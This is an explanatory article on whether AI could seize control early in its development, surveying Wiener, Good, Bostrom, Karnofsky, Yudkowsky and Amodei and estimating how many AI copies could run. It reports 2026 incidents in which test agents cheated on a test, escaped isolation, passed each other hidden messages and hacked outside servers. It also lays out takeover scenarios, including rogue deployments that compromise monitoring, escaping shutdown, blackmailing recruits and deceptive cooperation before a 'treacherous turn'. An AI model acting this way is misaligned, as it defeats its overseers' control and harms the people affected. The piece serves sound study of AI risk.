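# Whether an AI System Could Take Control of Humans Early in Its Development, and What Evidence Bears on It

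## What the claim means

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI system, or several acting together, gains control of human affairs and people cannot regain it. Much of the writing on the subject sets this in a future where AI is far more intelligent than people. Some researchers and company heads think it could happen sooner, while a developer is still building or testing the system, or while AI is still worse than people at many things.

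The idea drew wide attention in the summer of 2026. A modern AI system is a model, a very large program that a developer trains on text and practice tasks until it performs well. Developers also run models as agents, which use software tools to work through long tasks on their own. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers, and Meta disclosed a similar case in August. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, reported these incidents and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10%. Veiga wrote that no one knows how reasonable such fears are.

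"AI could dominate humans early" can mean several things, because "early" has at least three meanings and "dominate" can cover anything from a chatbot persuading people to the end of human self-government. Some of the resulting claims describe things that have already happened, while others have almost no defenders.

### Where the worry comes from

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that machines would eventually take control from humans.

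Nine years later Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), gave a reason to worry about machines that are not especially clever. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) argues that a machine can outdo people at a task without being more intelligent than they are, because it is faster and more precise over a limited range. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, a checkers program could already beat the person who had written it, although its endgame stayed clumsy. People can stop a machine in time only if they understand in time what it is doing, and Wiener worried that if they cannot keep up with it, they may not know "until too late, when to turn it off". For example, the owner of an automated bottle factory could go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that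 production should have stopped six months earlier, even if the machine were no cleverer than the owner.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and researchers still use the term for a rapid rise in AI ability in which AI does the research that improves it. Good thought people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

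Wiener thought people could lose control of a machine just because it acts fast and they don't understand it, while Good thought the danger begins once the machine is more intelligent than its makers. Their disagreement is largely about how early the danger starts, and it is still unresolved.

### What "early" can mean

Some people use "early" to mean early in a single system's life, before the developer has finished it and released it widely. The developer trains a model, tests it, and often deploys it internally for its own work, perhaps before the public knows it exists. A research model that is never released always counts as early in this sense, however capable it becomes.

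Others use "early" to refer to the ability of AI in general, and consider AI early until it outperforms people at nearly everything. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best humans in nearly every field of thought, is well past that point.

"Early" can also be measured by diffusion, the spread of a technology from invention into everyday use across an economy. A model might write excellent plans for running a power grid years before any grid operator connects it to the controls.

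"Early" can mean that an AI system is new and little used, or that its abilities are still limited, and a system can be early in one sense but not the other. A superintelligence that appeared in a laboratory tomorrow would be new and unadopted, but its abilities would be advanced. A mediocre system that had run payrolls, ports and power stations for twenty years would be early only in the sense that people still outperformed it at many tasks. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a scenario and still disagree about whether it happened "early".

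### From influence to takeover

Domination comes in degrees. The mildest is influence, in which a system changes what people believe or do but they can still refuse or switch it off. Someone who asks a chatbot which job to take and follows its answer is under its influence, but can ignore it tomorrow. Influence can still be strong. Wiener compared intelligent machines to a clever Greek philosopher enslaved to a less intelligent Roman, and said the slave must often have directed his master's actions instead of obeying him. But the philosopher held no office, and the Roman could always have sold him.

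Control of one domain, such as a computer network, goes further. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the clearest case. OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses, with fewer safeguards than it puts on its public products. An internal research model that the company did not intend to release was behind most of what followed. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without the internet, but they found ways to leave one another messages and got online. Looking for ways to cheat on the test, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Within days they had administrator-level access to several Hugging Face clusters (groups of linked servers), and by July 19 they also had it on a research cluster at OpenAI.

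People stopped the agents after a security alert on July 19 led to an investigation. OpenAI began shutting down the test runs and later quarantined the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot", which in this debate means a failed or limited harmful act by an AI system that alerts people to a larger danger. The agents controlled parts of two companies' networks until the companies took back control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fears that within 6 to 12 months it could become possible for a swarm of agents to seize the whole internet. Even that would be control of a domain, though an enormous one.

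Takeover means AI control of human affairs that people can no longer reverse. It has never happened, so it has to be illustrated with a scenario. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, sketched one that begins inside an AI company. The outside investigators of the July incident, including Cotra, found about 1,200 agents communicating and about 700 attacking Hugging Face together. In the scenario, agents set up a rogue deployment, a group of AI agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. They compromise the monitoring that could expose them and draw newer, more capable models into the group. The company keeps handing work to AI until the rogue agents in effect run both the company and its research. By then, governments and armies may depend on the same systems, and the agents can seize hard power.

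The table crosses the meanings of "early" with the degrees of control.

| | Influence | Control of one domain | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training, testing or internal deployment | Already true | Happened in July 2026, for some days | Disputed |
| Before AI outperforms people at nearly everything | Already true | Happened in July 2026, for some days | Disputed |
| Before AI is in everyday use across the economy | Already true, among the people who use it | Possible wherever the domain already runs on networked computers | Few assert it, unless AI first far surpasses people |

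The dispute is partly about how close AI systems are to being able to take over. Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating investigators knew of six months before, the July incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra also expects agents to be capable of a rogue deployment within six months. A reader of the post listed mechanisms that might complete a takeover, including superhuman persuasion, a robot coup and biological or nuclear threats, and thought most of them would not be available that soon. Another reader replied that the six months applied only to the rogue deployment, and that the later steps would take longer. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 independent experts advised on, is more cautious. According to Veiga, it finds early signs of some relevant abilities in current systems, at levels too low for a loss of control,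 and calls the risk "unusually ambiguous". The report came out before the July incident, so it doesn't take the incident into account. Cotra's "50%" is an impression, and it indicates how close takeover is only if the remaining steps resemble the ones already taken. They may not, since breaking into servers that nobody is watching closely may be very different from keeping control of a company whose staff are searching for the intruder.

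An AI system can be called early because it is unreleased, because it is weaker than people at much of what matters, or because the world does not yet depend on AI. Hardly anyone claims that a system could take over while all three are true. Cotra's scenario starts inside a developer's own computers, but by the end the models are more capable, and governments and armies already rely on them.

### Capability, access and power

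Capability is what an AI system can do when it has the task, the tools and the computing power. Access is what it can actually reach, including networks, computing power, money, machines, and people who act on its word. Power is what it ends up controlling. For example, a skilled safecracker in a prison cell has the capability to open most vaults but no access to any. Picking the cell lock would use that capability to gain access. Even an hour alone in a vault would not give the safecracker control of the bank, because the police would be on their way.

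A new employee can gain access without breaking into anything. An accountant may know how to move a firm's money on the first day but have no password for its bank account. Once the accountant has done good work for a year, the employer provides the password, and some years later may put the accountant in charge of the whole finance department.

In the July incident, the agents broke through real barriers, so it was more than a configuration error. But OpenAI had also connected their sealed-off environments to an internal service with limited internet access for routine software installation, and an account that leaves out this connection overstates what the agents were able to do.

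Some definitions of advanced AI combine capability with access. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* defines "powerful AI" as a system that can prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software, and that also has internet access, orders materials and gives directions to people. This definition may be sensible for forecasting what AI will do for science or business, but using it to assess early takeover assumes too much, because much of the disagreement is about whether a system would get that access and who could cut it off.

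### When it would be too late to stop

One standard for takeover is what writers on strategy call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose one's will on all rivals and to keep doing so. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) define it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to sustain that position indefinitely. They doubt that even a state with sole possession of AI better than people at most or all mental work could achieve this. Such a state would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could accept, which would require meeting several difficult technical conditions at once. They are writing about the United States using AI as a tool. An AI system seeking the same position for itself would start without an army or territory, but it would also have no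 cities that rivals could strike in retaliation.

In 2025, a participant on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, proposed calling an AI "takeover-capable" once plausible interventions on known human institutions within a few months would no longer be enough to prevent a plausible takeover. That could be because the AI can take over by itself, or because a group of people could use it to take over almost immediately and then resist interference. A rogue deployment inside OpenAI would not qualify if outsiders could defeat it by forcing the company to tighten its security and controls.

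Another participant asked what could count as stopping China if no other country could build powerful AI, given that China could develop its own supply chains and put its data centres underground. The proposer replied that delay was enough. This makes the standard much harder to meet, because a system is takeover-capable only when determined people might be unable even to cause a delay.

By that test, the agents of July 2026 came nowhere near taking control, since one company's staff shut them down within days of the alert. The weeks before the alert are less reassuring, because the company could have intervened all along but did not understand enough to do so, which is very close to what Wiener had described. One team at OpenAI had noticed unauthorised messages and internet use in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know what the messages meant. Their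 repairs happened to wipe the agents' message board, and by July 8 the agents had built another.

### People who use AI to seize power

If a government or company used obedient AI to overpower its rivals, perhaps early in the technology's development, people would be in control rather than the AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these two outcomes. Under the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. The extinction doctrine largely shares the same expectations about the pace and extent of progress, but predicts that humanity will lose control of the superintelligence. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work without overturning the economic or political order.

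Dominance differs from extinction in whether the operators stay in charge, which depends on whose aims prevail when the operator's and the system's aims conflict. A ruler whose police and army ran on AI might not find out whose aims would prevail until such a conflict arose, so the distinction would be harder to apply in a crisis than it is to define. The claim about early AI control concerns cases where the system's aims prevail.

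### Three views and what divides them

There are three broad views on how soon an AI system could take control of humans. The first is that an unfinished system could do so, most likely by starting inside the company building it. The second, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularize, is that AI would take control only after becoming far more capable than people. The third is that AI gains power only as people hand it over, so the pace depends on what institutions choose to delegate.

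People who hold these views disagree about which abilities an AI would need to take control, and whether it would have them before AI outperforms people in general. They disagree about how easily it could use those abilities to gain access when people are guarding against it. They also disagree about whether a system with its own aims would act while it was still weak or wait until it was likely to win, and whether past technologies and conquerors show that a small lead can be enough. Much depends on how far incidents in tests with reduced safeguards are evidence on these questions.

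## The case that an unfinished system could take control

People who think an AI system could take control before AI is generally more capable than people mostly point to the number of copies a developer could run. Training a model costs far more than running it, so a developer that has trained one can soon run a great many copies. The copies work fast, don't need sleep and can pass on what they learn. If each could do roughly what a skilled person does at a computer, enough of them working together might overpower humanity, even if no single copy were cleverer than the people who built it.

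Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on the blog Cold Takes. He used "defeat" literally, to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Bostrom and others had imagined a superintelligence that wins by outwitting everyone and inventing overpowering weapons. Karnofsky agreed that such a system could win, but thought the danger would exist even without one. He argued that people would have reason to worry if a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet, and that a large population of AI systems without bodies would be in much the same position.

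Karnofsky sets aside the question of motive. He supposes that, for some odd reason, people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them, and considers who would win. This keeps the argument simple, but its conclusion applies only if the systems do coordinate against people. If hundreds of millions of copies each did what a different customer wanted, they would be a workforce that nobody needed to defeat.

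### How many copies there could be

Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ operations (single additions or multiplications) and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so that is about 300 million years of work by one copy, or one year of work by 300 million copies. If the developer had trained the system in three months, the same chips could run four times as many copies at once.

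Karnofsky pointed out that several hundred million copies would be over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The number could then grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware.

Karnofsky made these assumptions in 2022 about a system that might arrive around 2036. He adapted them from a report by Cotra on how much computing power it might take to train and run AI that could transform the economy. Leading systems now do a good deal of skilled computer work, so it is possible to redo the calculation with estimates for real models. Developers rarely publish the inputs, and most of the figures come from outsiders.

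The research group Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for the largest models of 2026 and names Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the probable example.

A model produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words), so estimating the computation needed to run it at human speed requires an assumption about how many tokens make up a person's thinking. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion operations for each token. It assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. That is a little over eight tokens a second, so a copy of GPT-5 thinking at human speed would use between 8 × 10¹¹ and 5 × 10¹² operations per second. The only figure for Mythos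 is a guess by a commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* that the model uses about 800 billion of its parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, a copy at human speed would need about 1.3 × 10¹³ operations per second.

| Assumptions | Operations to train | Operations per second to run one copy | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, for a system around 2036 | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | About 300 million |
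| Grok 4's training, GPT-5's lowest running cost | 5 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10¹¹ | About 19 million |
| Grok 4's training, GPT-5's highest running cost | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10¹² | About 3 million |
| Forum estimates for Mythos 5 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹³ | About 3 million |

The answer falls from 300 million to between 3 and 19 million because, compared with Karnofsky's assumptions, Grok 4 took about 2,000 times less computing power to train, while GPT-5 takes only 20 to 120 times less to run. The second and third rows are especially rough estimates because they combine the computing power one company used for training with the computing power another company's model needs to run.

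Thinking speed is also an imperfect measure of how much work a system can do. A copy can run around the clock, the equivalent of three eight-hour shifts a day. But GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, while a person thinks only about 30,000 tokens in that time. Epoch AI also assumes that chips serving a model to users run at only 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed, which is generally lower than in training.

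Epoch AI avoided some of these problems by starting from the hardware OpenAI had for running models in 2025, equivalent to about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It combined what those chips could produce with data on ChatGPT use to estimate about 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing by human thinking speed gives 80 million workers, while dividing by the tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch's combined estimate is 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Karnofsky's number is at the top of that range.

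Other writers have also forecast very large AI populations. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post that compares ways of making such estimates, expected "perhaps 100 million human-equivalents" soon after AI matches general human ability. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies on 6% of its computing power, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Together they would match the thinking time of 50 million people, although the forecast assumes they are much more capable than human workers.

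The numbers are also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026), the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the latest year measured. If OpenAI's capacity had grown at that rate, its 7 million workers would have become about 30 million of the same quality. Training runs have been growing about fivefold a year. If that continued from Grok 4, they would reach Karnofsky's 10³⁰ operations around 2030. The number of copies would grow more slowly than the size of training runs, because larger models need more computing power to run.

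Companies seem to be able to run large numbers of AI copies before those copies have the abilities needed to take control. On some measures, a single company can already run millions of copies, more than the 2.1 million people who work for the world's largest employer, and they have not overpowered anyone. Epoch AI warns that OpenAI could not use them to do the jobs of 7 million people, because there are many tasks the models cannot do however many copies work on them. Karnofsky's argument requires copies that can do anything a remote worker can, share an aim, and have somewhere to run where their owners can't switch them off.

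### From many copies to an overpowering force

The obvious objection to Karnofsky is that people would unplug the servers once the copies caused trouble. The most detailed part of his post answers that the copies would try to obtain what he calls an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could run servers, do research and eventually build military equipment without interference.

The post describes how AI systems might get a headquarters if people have already put AI to work everywhere. A developer starts with hundreds of millions of copies, some of which look for ways to run more copies on the same chips while others make money. Over the years, companies give AI systems a part in high-level decisions, and perhaps let them operate vehicles, robots and military drones. The systems mostly behave well, because isolated attacks would fail. Some steal or exploit security holes, but these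 scattered incidents don't lead the world to give up AI. Meanwhile, the systems recruit people through deception, blackmail or sincere promises of better treatment later, and these people rent servers and buy land in their own names. Or the systems find security holes in a company's servers and use its server farm as their headquarters, faking the evidence of their work so that the company believes the farm is earning a profit.

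Once the copies have a safe place, they can expand it. They could hide underground or split up across many sites. They might look like a slightly sinister business for a long time. By the time the threat was clear, they could have enough weapons and allies that governments would hesitate to attack them, as they do with many small countries today. Finally, the copies would attack with biological weapons, robots, or control of other people's computers and military equipment, helped by AI systems elsewhere that people had been counting on.

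Karnofsky also considers a world that restricts human-level AI to a small fraction of its computing power. There, the danger is that a single copy escapes and uses the spare computing power, for which it would have few rivals. It could break into enough servers to make a few more copies of itself, recruit some people and rent more machines. From outside, this might look like an ordinary quantitative finance firm. In this version of the argument, AI is at an early stage in every sense when the copy escapes, but no longer is by the time the copies can fight anyone, because they have become numerous and rich.

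Even if many rival companies and governments have AI, their systems might not check one another the way armies do. Karnofsky argues that this check fails if the systems have more in common with each other than with their owners and are willing to coordinate. He expects warning signs but doubts they would be enough for people to notice in time, since civil wars and revolutions also have warning signs, and people still go from peace to fighting quickly once they see that others will join them.

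The weakest step in the argument is the escape from shutdown. Karnofsky thinks a large population of AI systems would "likely" find a way to avoid it, but calls the details speculative. Experts still disagree about this step. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technologies. Aguirre suggests that a system could run on a cloud provider's hardware, either paying its own way or running without the knowledge of the people paying, and says "They can't unplug you." John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, calls the idea of models popping up all over the world completely unrealistic for now, because capable models need massive data centres and few places could host them.

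Thickstun is right that a leading model won't run on a hacked laptop, but it may not need a whole data centre. *My picture of the present in AI* discusses how efficiently large models run on a single rack of 72 linked chips. Such a rack costs millions of dollars, and many are outside the companies that build the leading models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds that a lot of the world's AI computing power belongs to others, although the top labs may come to hold a much larger share within a few years. An escaped copy would therefore have places to run, but it would still have to pay for the hardware or hide on it, and millions of copies would be far harder to hide than one.

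### Whether AI would first need a civilisation

Another objection is that one clever being could not take control by itself. Human power comes from a whole civilisation, with its farms, factories and billions of specialists. Perhaps AI would have to build something similar first, which would give people decades to notice.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want governments to stop the development of superintelligence. They reply in *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book. They think the hard part with computers is solving a problem at all, and that volume and speed come soon after. For a few years only the most expensive computers could recognise speech or draw three-dimensional scenes in real time, and then ordinary ones could. A human worker takes decades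 to raise and educate, whereas a developer can copy a trained AI cheaply. If a million running copies of some AI would be dangerous, there will probably not be much time between when the AI becomes clever enough and when a million copies exist.

They estimated that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any moment in August 2025. Epoch's figure of 7 million is much higher because it counts days of human work, not running copies. Yudkowsky and Soares don't put much weight on either kind of comparison, since they doubt that an AI instance will ever be much like a person.

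People who make this case expect AI to use the farms and factories that humans have already built. It could run on existing computers, have existing robots build better robot factories, and order biological materials from existing laboratories, until it no longer needed people. It would start with all of human industry, which humans had to develop after starting with nothing on the savannah.

This is a good answer on the question of numbers, and the estimates of copies above support it, but it is less useful for showing that a merely human-level system could win. Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about a superintelligence when they say that bootstrapping from human industry wouldn't be especially hard. Using a factory that people own also means keeping those people at work, either because they don't know whom they are working for or because they have been persuaded, paid or threatened. A superintelligence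 might find that easy, but the objection was about whether several million ordinary minds could do it.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a story in which an AI system acts before it is superintelligent. A company called Galvanic builds a model called Sable and runs it on an enormous number of chips to work on mathematical problems. Sable develops aims of its own and hides them. Copies escape the company's control, acquire money and computing power, and work through people who mostly don't know whom they are helping. Sable cannot yet safely build a superintelligence because it does not know how to make a more capable successor share its aims. It releases an engineered disease that leaves people reliant on AI for treatments and labour. Superintelligence comes later, and humanity does not survive.

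Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as an illustration, not a prediction. It counts as an early takeover because a newly built model starts the sequence, and Sable strikes before AI far surpasses people at everything. But Sable already designs diseases better than nearly any human expert, so the story depends at least as much on a few exceptional abilities as on the number of copies. This differs from Karnofsky's case, in which a great many copies with ordinary skill are enough.

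### Amodei's forecast

Karnofsky was writing about a system that might arrive in the 2030s, whereas Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 is about the next year. He starts from the July incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The economic damage was minimal, but he believes a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment (the gap between what a system pursues and what its developers want) could have caused a catastrophe. He also thinks AI has been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. He therefore worries that a swarm of this kind might be able to seize the whole internet within 6 to 12 months and hold it with a "persistent botnet", a network of computers hijacked by malicious software that survives efforts to remove it. He adds that the botnet could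 do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the damage would grow if AI became more powerful without guardrails.

Amodei claimed that a swarm could be capable of this, but he did not say that the agents of July could do it or that such a botnet would probably appear. His forecast assumes that capabilities keep accelerating and that developers don't fix the misalignment in the meantime, and in the essay he urges them to fix it. He wants companies to slow the improvement of their models, starting by having outside evaluators work inside each company, which Anthropic has promised to allow. He believes that even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. The forecast is also limited to computers and money and does not extend to control over people.

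Some of these details were lost in the news coverage. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*, gave the full time range in the headline but shortened it to "within half a year" afterward. Ortutay reported billions of dollars in damage, whereas the essay says hundreds of billions. Amodei's period runs from March to September 2027, so nobody can yet say whether he was right.

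Amodei has seen more of Anthropic's unreleased work than almost any critic has. He also runs a company that profits when people believe its products are powerful, and he acknowledges that critics have accused it of hype. His forecast would be easier to judge if he had explained how the botnet would spread and survive. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, found few specifics and noted that Amodei seemed to be extrapolating from a hacking test for which OpenAI had turned off its agents' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous activity).

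### What security specialists dispute

Several security specialists told Sabin that they found the forecast hard to believe. Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, said taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible, and expensive even for AI agents. The internet is a patchwork of different networks and technologies, so a break-in that works on one part may not work on another. Dhamani also thought it more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice. Reading data on most servers is very different from locking out their owners, and keeping the owners locked out for a year would be harder still.

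Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, described the computing power that a swarm of AI agents needs as "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". A traditional botnet hijacks poorly protected devices and then costs its operator little, because the malicious software is small and the devices' owners pay for the electricity. A swarm of AI agents has to run large models the whole time. If it uses a commercial model, the provider can monitor the activity and cut it off. If it uses an open model, which anyone can download, no provider can cut it off, but someone still has to pay for the chips.

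Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, was harsher and called the malicious swarm "far-fetched". He complained that people can invent any number of science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how to get from the idea to reality.

Other specialists thought that a swarm could do enormous harm without taking over everything. Jack Nelson, head of security at the software company Ivanti, told Sabin that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous", because thousands of agents making good enough decisions at machine speed could cause serious disruption. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, thought swarms could already do many billions of dollars in damage, and could have a global effect by compromising only a few widely used software providers.

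Madduluri's point somewhat weakens Dhamani's. The internet's networks differ, but many of them run the same few products. In 2024, as Ortutay recalls, one security company's faulty update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world, though nobody meant to cause harm. Researchers at the company Calif have since used AI models to help build a worm that could hijack accounts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking on anything. But each example involves a single product, which is far less than "the entire internet".

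Lee's point about computing power holds up better, although the constraint may be looser than it sounds. The agents would not have to run on the machines they hijack. A few thousand copies in data centres could find security holes and write malicious software, which could then run on millions of ordinary devices at almost no cost. The copies would be few enough to pay for, but their servers would be an obvious target for anyone trying to stop them. The commercial cut-off also works only for abilities that open models lack. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best open model was 6 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones in its ability to attack and defend computers. Running the agents is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023, so a group of agents that costs a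 million dollars to run this year might cost less than a hundred thousand next year.

Defenders have access to the same models, and so far ordinary people have not felt much difference. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed US adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. This is mildly reassuring about everyday crime, but it is little evidence about a swarm, which would be rare and would not show up in a survey until it happened.

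The specialists have good reasons to doubt that a botnet will cover the whole internet by September 2027. Those reasons are weaker against a swarm that does many billions of dollars in damage, which Madduluri thinks is already possible. Amodei's forecast of hundreds of billions is much higher.

### From control of computers to control of people

Suppose Amodei's botnet did appear and controlled most of the world's networked computers. According to Ortutay, this could mean attacks on electrical grids, water and transport systems, and banks. People would suffer and some would die. But a system that can break things cannot necessarily make people obey it. After the 2024 outage, airlines and hospitals repaired their computers and carried on, and the company whose update had stopped them gained no control over them. Even hundreds of billions of dollars in damage is less than 1% of the world's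 annual output.

A botnet with a purpose would be worse than an accident because it could make demands. It could threaten to shut off a city's water unless officials complied, or it could read their messages and blackmail them. It could also disrupt any organised response, since the people trying to remove it would be using phones and computers it might control.

However, the copies would need electricity, cooling and replacement parts, which people provide using the same grids, roads and banks that the botnet could attack. An all-out attack on these systems would probably shut down the botnet too. People could also disconnect machines, wipe them and reinstall their software, at great cost, and the botnet would have to keep regaining access while they did so. To make its control irreversible, the botnet would need people to keep the power on because they did not know about it, were paid by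 it, or were too frightened to stop.

A botnet would give the copies places to run and possibly money, which they need to set up the headquarters in Karnofsky's argument. They would still have to persuade or coerce enough people to defend it, and obtain weapons or other means of holding off governments that by then would know about them and be looking for the servers. The estimates of the number of copies and the dispute over botnets have little bearing on whether they could do that.

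## The case that control would come only after AI far surpasses people

Many people who worry about AI takeover expect it only after AI has far surpassed people. They reason that millions of AI copies with ordinary abilities would have to fight people while depending on them for electricity and repairs, and that a far more intelligent system might find a way around this problem that nobody had thought of. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) sets out the best-known version of this view. If he is right, a system of roughly human ability would probably lose a fight for control. But the period before superintelligence might be too short for people to prepare, and a system could behave well throughout it.

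### Bostrom's four stages

Bostrom describes a takeover by a single AI system. In the first stage, its programmers do most of the work of improving it, though it gradually does more of this work itself. The second stage begins when it becomes better at designing AI than they are. Each improvement then helps it find the next one, which produces the intelligence explosion that Good described. Bostrom thinks a system this good at improving itself could acquire whatever other skills it lacked, including strategy, persuasion, hacking and the invention of new technology.

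In the third stage the system prepares in secret. If its makers have kept it on an isolated computer, it persuades them to let it out or escapes through a security hole. It gathers money and computing power while pretending to cooperate. In the last stage it no longer needs secrecy and acts openly, perhaps by using weapons it has invented and hidden around the world.

In Karnofsky's scenario, the copies collect servers and land while they are still about as capable as people, whereas Bostrom's system improves itself first and collects resources afterward. The order affects how much warning people would get. If Karnofsky is right, investigators have years to notice stolen money and suspicious tenants in data centres, but if Bostrom is right, there may be nothing to notice until the system is already far more intelligent than the investigators.

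Developers now improve AI mainly by training new models on huge numbers of expensive chips, whereas Bostrom imagined a program that could redesign itself, perhaps on fairly modest hardware. An intelligence explosion would therefore probably start as a company's research programme, with AI doing more and more of the research and the company paying for it. The company would know that its models were improving quickly, but might not know what they were going to do.

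### The treacherous turn

Bostrom argues that judging whether a system is safe by how it behaves while it is still weak could fail badly. A system that wants something its makers would forbid has reason to behave well for as long as they can stop it, so a dangerous system that understood its position would behave as well as a safe one. Once it was strong enough to win, the dangerous system would stop cooperating, which Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn".

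He imagines years of experience that seem to show AI getting safer. As the technology improves, self-driving vehicles crash less and military drones hit fewer wrong targets. People conclude that more intelligent systems are more trustworthy, and anyone who still worries has to explain a long record of false alarms. The evidence is real, but all of it comes from systems that could not have taken control.

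The turn can happen without a secret plan. Suppose a system's goal is to make its owner happy. While it is weak, it can best do this by being helpful. When it becomes much more capable, it discovers that it could put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the owner's brain. Its goal has not changed and it has never lied, but its earlier behaviour was a poor guide to what it would do with more options.

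Amadori and colleagues describe a range of possibilities, from a sudden takeover by a system that has been acting cooperative to people gradually ceding control. The July incident doesn't fit the sudden version very well. The agents at OpenAI broke rules long before they could have gained anything by it, and one team noticed. A treacherous turn requires a system that can hide its aims before it can overpower people, and those agents either could not hide their aims or did not try. But if another system were hiding its aims successfully, there would be no incident to compare with this one.

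### How AI research could speed itself up

How long people have before superintelligence depends partly on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner. Researchers often study this with a simple model of software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a fixed set of chips can do. When it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI system.

Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling that total would double efficiency twice, making it four times as high.

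Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. Because good ideas get harder to find, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to double efficiency once. Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But each doubling also gives the developer twice as many AI researchers, so the next one takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long.

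If the first doubling takes six months and *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, so the second takes 4.2 months and the third takes 3. Even an endless series of these doublings would take only 6 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 20 months. If *r* is 0.8, AI keeps improving but more and more slowly, because each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last. The second takes 7.1 months and the third takes 8.5.

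| Value of *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 29 months | 12 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 2 months | 3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 8 days | 20 months |

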